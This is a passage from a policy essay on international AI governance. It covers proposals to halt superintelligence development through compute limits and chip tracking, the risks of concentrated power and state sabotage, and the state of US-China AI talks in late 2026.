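Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, believe that nobody, including any public body, yet knows how to align a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose first stopping everyone from building one. Their draft agreement uses the same limit of 10²⁴ operations and would require coalition authorities to approve and monitor any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States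 and China would lead the coalition through an executive council and use their influence, and sanctions if necessary, to bring in nearly every other country.

They say the agreement has to be so wide because developers outside it would catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

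To enforce the limit, governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones with the help of intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Running at 40% of full speed, 16 such chips would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one, so small groups would find it hard to cheat.

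The upper limit is very low by present standards. EFAI's proposed computing allotment would reach it in about two and a half days, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing power as it allows. But if better methods kept cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3.2 each year, developers could legally train a model as good as Grok 4 in a little over five years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some research on AI algorithms. That would be harder to police than chips because researchers can develop ideas with little equipment.

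The draft acknowledges that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and authoritarian governments would gain some openings. It also concedes that the political will does not exist today.

One possible condition Finke considers for raising the limit and ending such a halt is the creation of a joint global project, which Scher and colleagues also include among their conditions. States could easily verify that the project existed, and it would let them divide resources between capability and safety without fear of being overtaken. But they would give up a lot of sovereignty, and few treaties offer a precedent. If the condition required a particular state to join, that state could prolong the halt by refusing.

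Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the halt for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances a state could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A rival outside the agreement therefore could not build one and catch up before the members were free to respond.

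| Arrangement | Who must agree | What restrains outsiders | How members enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pacing | The leading companies | Nothing | Reputation, auditors and evaluators |
| Merger | Companies, shareholders, competition authorities | Nothing, beyond the difficulty of catching up | Contracts and shared ownership |
| Allied partnership | The United States and states in the chip supply chain | Loss of advanced chips | A chip registry, audits and inspections |
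| MAGIC | Every state able to host frontier training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations | Regulators and emergency halts |
| US-China halt | Both powers, then nearly all other states | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions | Chip tracking, inspections and intelligence |

A consortium would still have to compete under voluntary pacing, while under a chips agreement it might have only foreign projects to worry about. Under a strict halt, it would have to become the permitted project or give up frontier training, and the United States and China would probably decide which.

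### Concentrated power

A project with no competitors would not be under pressure to hurry, but it would also lack the checks that competitors provide. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the British research group Forethought have written about the danger of AI concentrating power. When several developers have similar systems, none can easily dominate the rest, and governments and customers can turn to another supplier. If one project had systems far ahead of everyone else's, a few people who controlled it might be able to seize power. A spy or would-be dictator would also need to infiltrate or capture only one project.

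Brundage agrees that this could make matters much worse, but replies that capabilities can be centralized while power over them is spread widely. Important decisions could require approval from many parties, and the public could help set the acceptable level of risk. Some decisions could go to people chosen by lot, who would have no company or government to favour. He gives CERN and electricity networks as examples of centralized facilities under broad control.

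These examples are only partly reassuring. A power company's managers cannot use electricity to defeat the government that regulates them, but the managers of an AI project with a large enough lead might be able to use AI to do so. The project's internal checks would have to work before it had such a lead, because afterwards nobody outside could enforce them. Wide control also has risks. Brundage worries that a member with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the joint one down.

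Governments could keep two or three joint projects instead of one. Each could watch the others, and none would have a monopoly. This would bring back some competition, though in the race model two well-informed teams run a lower risk of disaster than five.

### Sabotage by a frightened rival

States outside a leading project might attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let another gain complete dominance through AI. A threatened state could spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres if those attacks failed. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

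The allied partnership is the most exposed to this danger. It would concentrate frontier training in a few large facilities, deny chips to China and aim for a clear lead, roughly the combination a rival would fear most. A consortium as far behind as EFAI would hardly be worth attacking, but the danger would grow as it caught up.

The partnership could reduce rivals' fear by letting them inspect its work and promising them a share of the benefits. Inspectors could confirm that it was not training a system for military use. But they would also learn where its facilities were and how they worked, which would help an attacker. Brundage hopes the project would eventually include adversaries, and a state is much less likely to sabotage a project it helps to run.

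Fear of sabotage could also encourage restraint, since a state that expects an attack may decide not to race. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, while AI progress and sabotage can be harder to detect. A government might misjudge how close a rival is to dominance, mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack, or overlook a rival whose progress comes from better algorithms instead of a new data centre. I would not want a consortium's safety to depend on these judgements.

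### Whether a laboratory distracts from a treaty

Some critics think governments should not build a joint laboratory. They think the main obstacles to safe AI are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, which more research would not remove. They want states to agree now on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an agency like the IAEA to inspect for violations. In their view, a laboratory that merged the leading companies during a pause would be valuable but is very unlikely. They expect governments would instead build another competitor, two or three generations behind the leading companies.

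That estimate depends on what counts as a generation. By the earlier calculation, a developer with a fiftieth of the leader's budget would be about 19 months behind. OpenAI took 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the gap would be about one and a half generations. Companies release smaller improvements more often, and if counting those makes a generation six to nine months long, the critics' estimate is about right. In either case, the consortium would be too far behind to restrain anyone by example.

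Past treaties partly support the critics. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to study ozone loss, and the Montreal Protocol later limited the chemicals that caused it. Finke points out that AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so an AI agreement would need restrictions while the research continued.

That speed is also the best reply to the critics, because a treaty may arrive too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Seven European states could launch EFAI without American or Chinese approval, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would be nearly useless unless both countries joined.

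The two efforts compete for ministers' attention more than for money or staff. A laboratory could even help make a treaty possible. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would let inspectors tell whether someone was training a new model or only running an old one. These mechanisms need more development, and until they work, inspectors would need continual physical access to the chips. A publicly funded laboratory could develop and test them without a frontier model of its own, so it could help restrain the leading developers even if it were well behind them.

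### What the United States and China have agreed

The stronger arrangements mostly depend on the American and Chinese governments, which have begun to discuss AI but have accepted no limits on its development. Trump and Xi Jinping reached no formal agreement on AI when they met in Washington in September 2026, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But American officials had already announced plans for a line for the two sides to alert each other to AI incidents. The White House expected a new dialogue to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

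Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the governments wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the alert channel. These aims are useful, but none would slow either country down. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

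At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. That position rules out an international agency with binding powers for now, so it also rules out MAGIC and the draft halt.

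The next day Bessent announced one agreement, that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. They were probably able to agree because each can keep a person in charge of its weapons without slowing its AI development. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne does not report any separate session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen.

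Chips remain the main dispute. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November restrictions, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that a trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time. An agreement that traded chips for inspections would need progress on the main dispute. Sharing methods for testing models would be easier, and a consortium with good tests could contribute even if it never reached the frontier.
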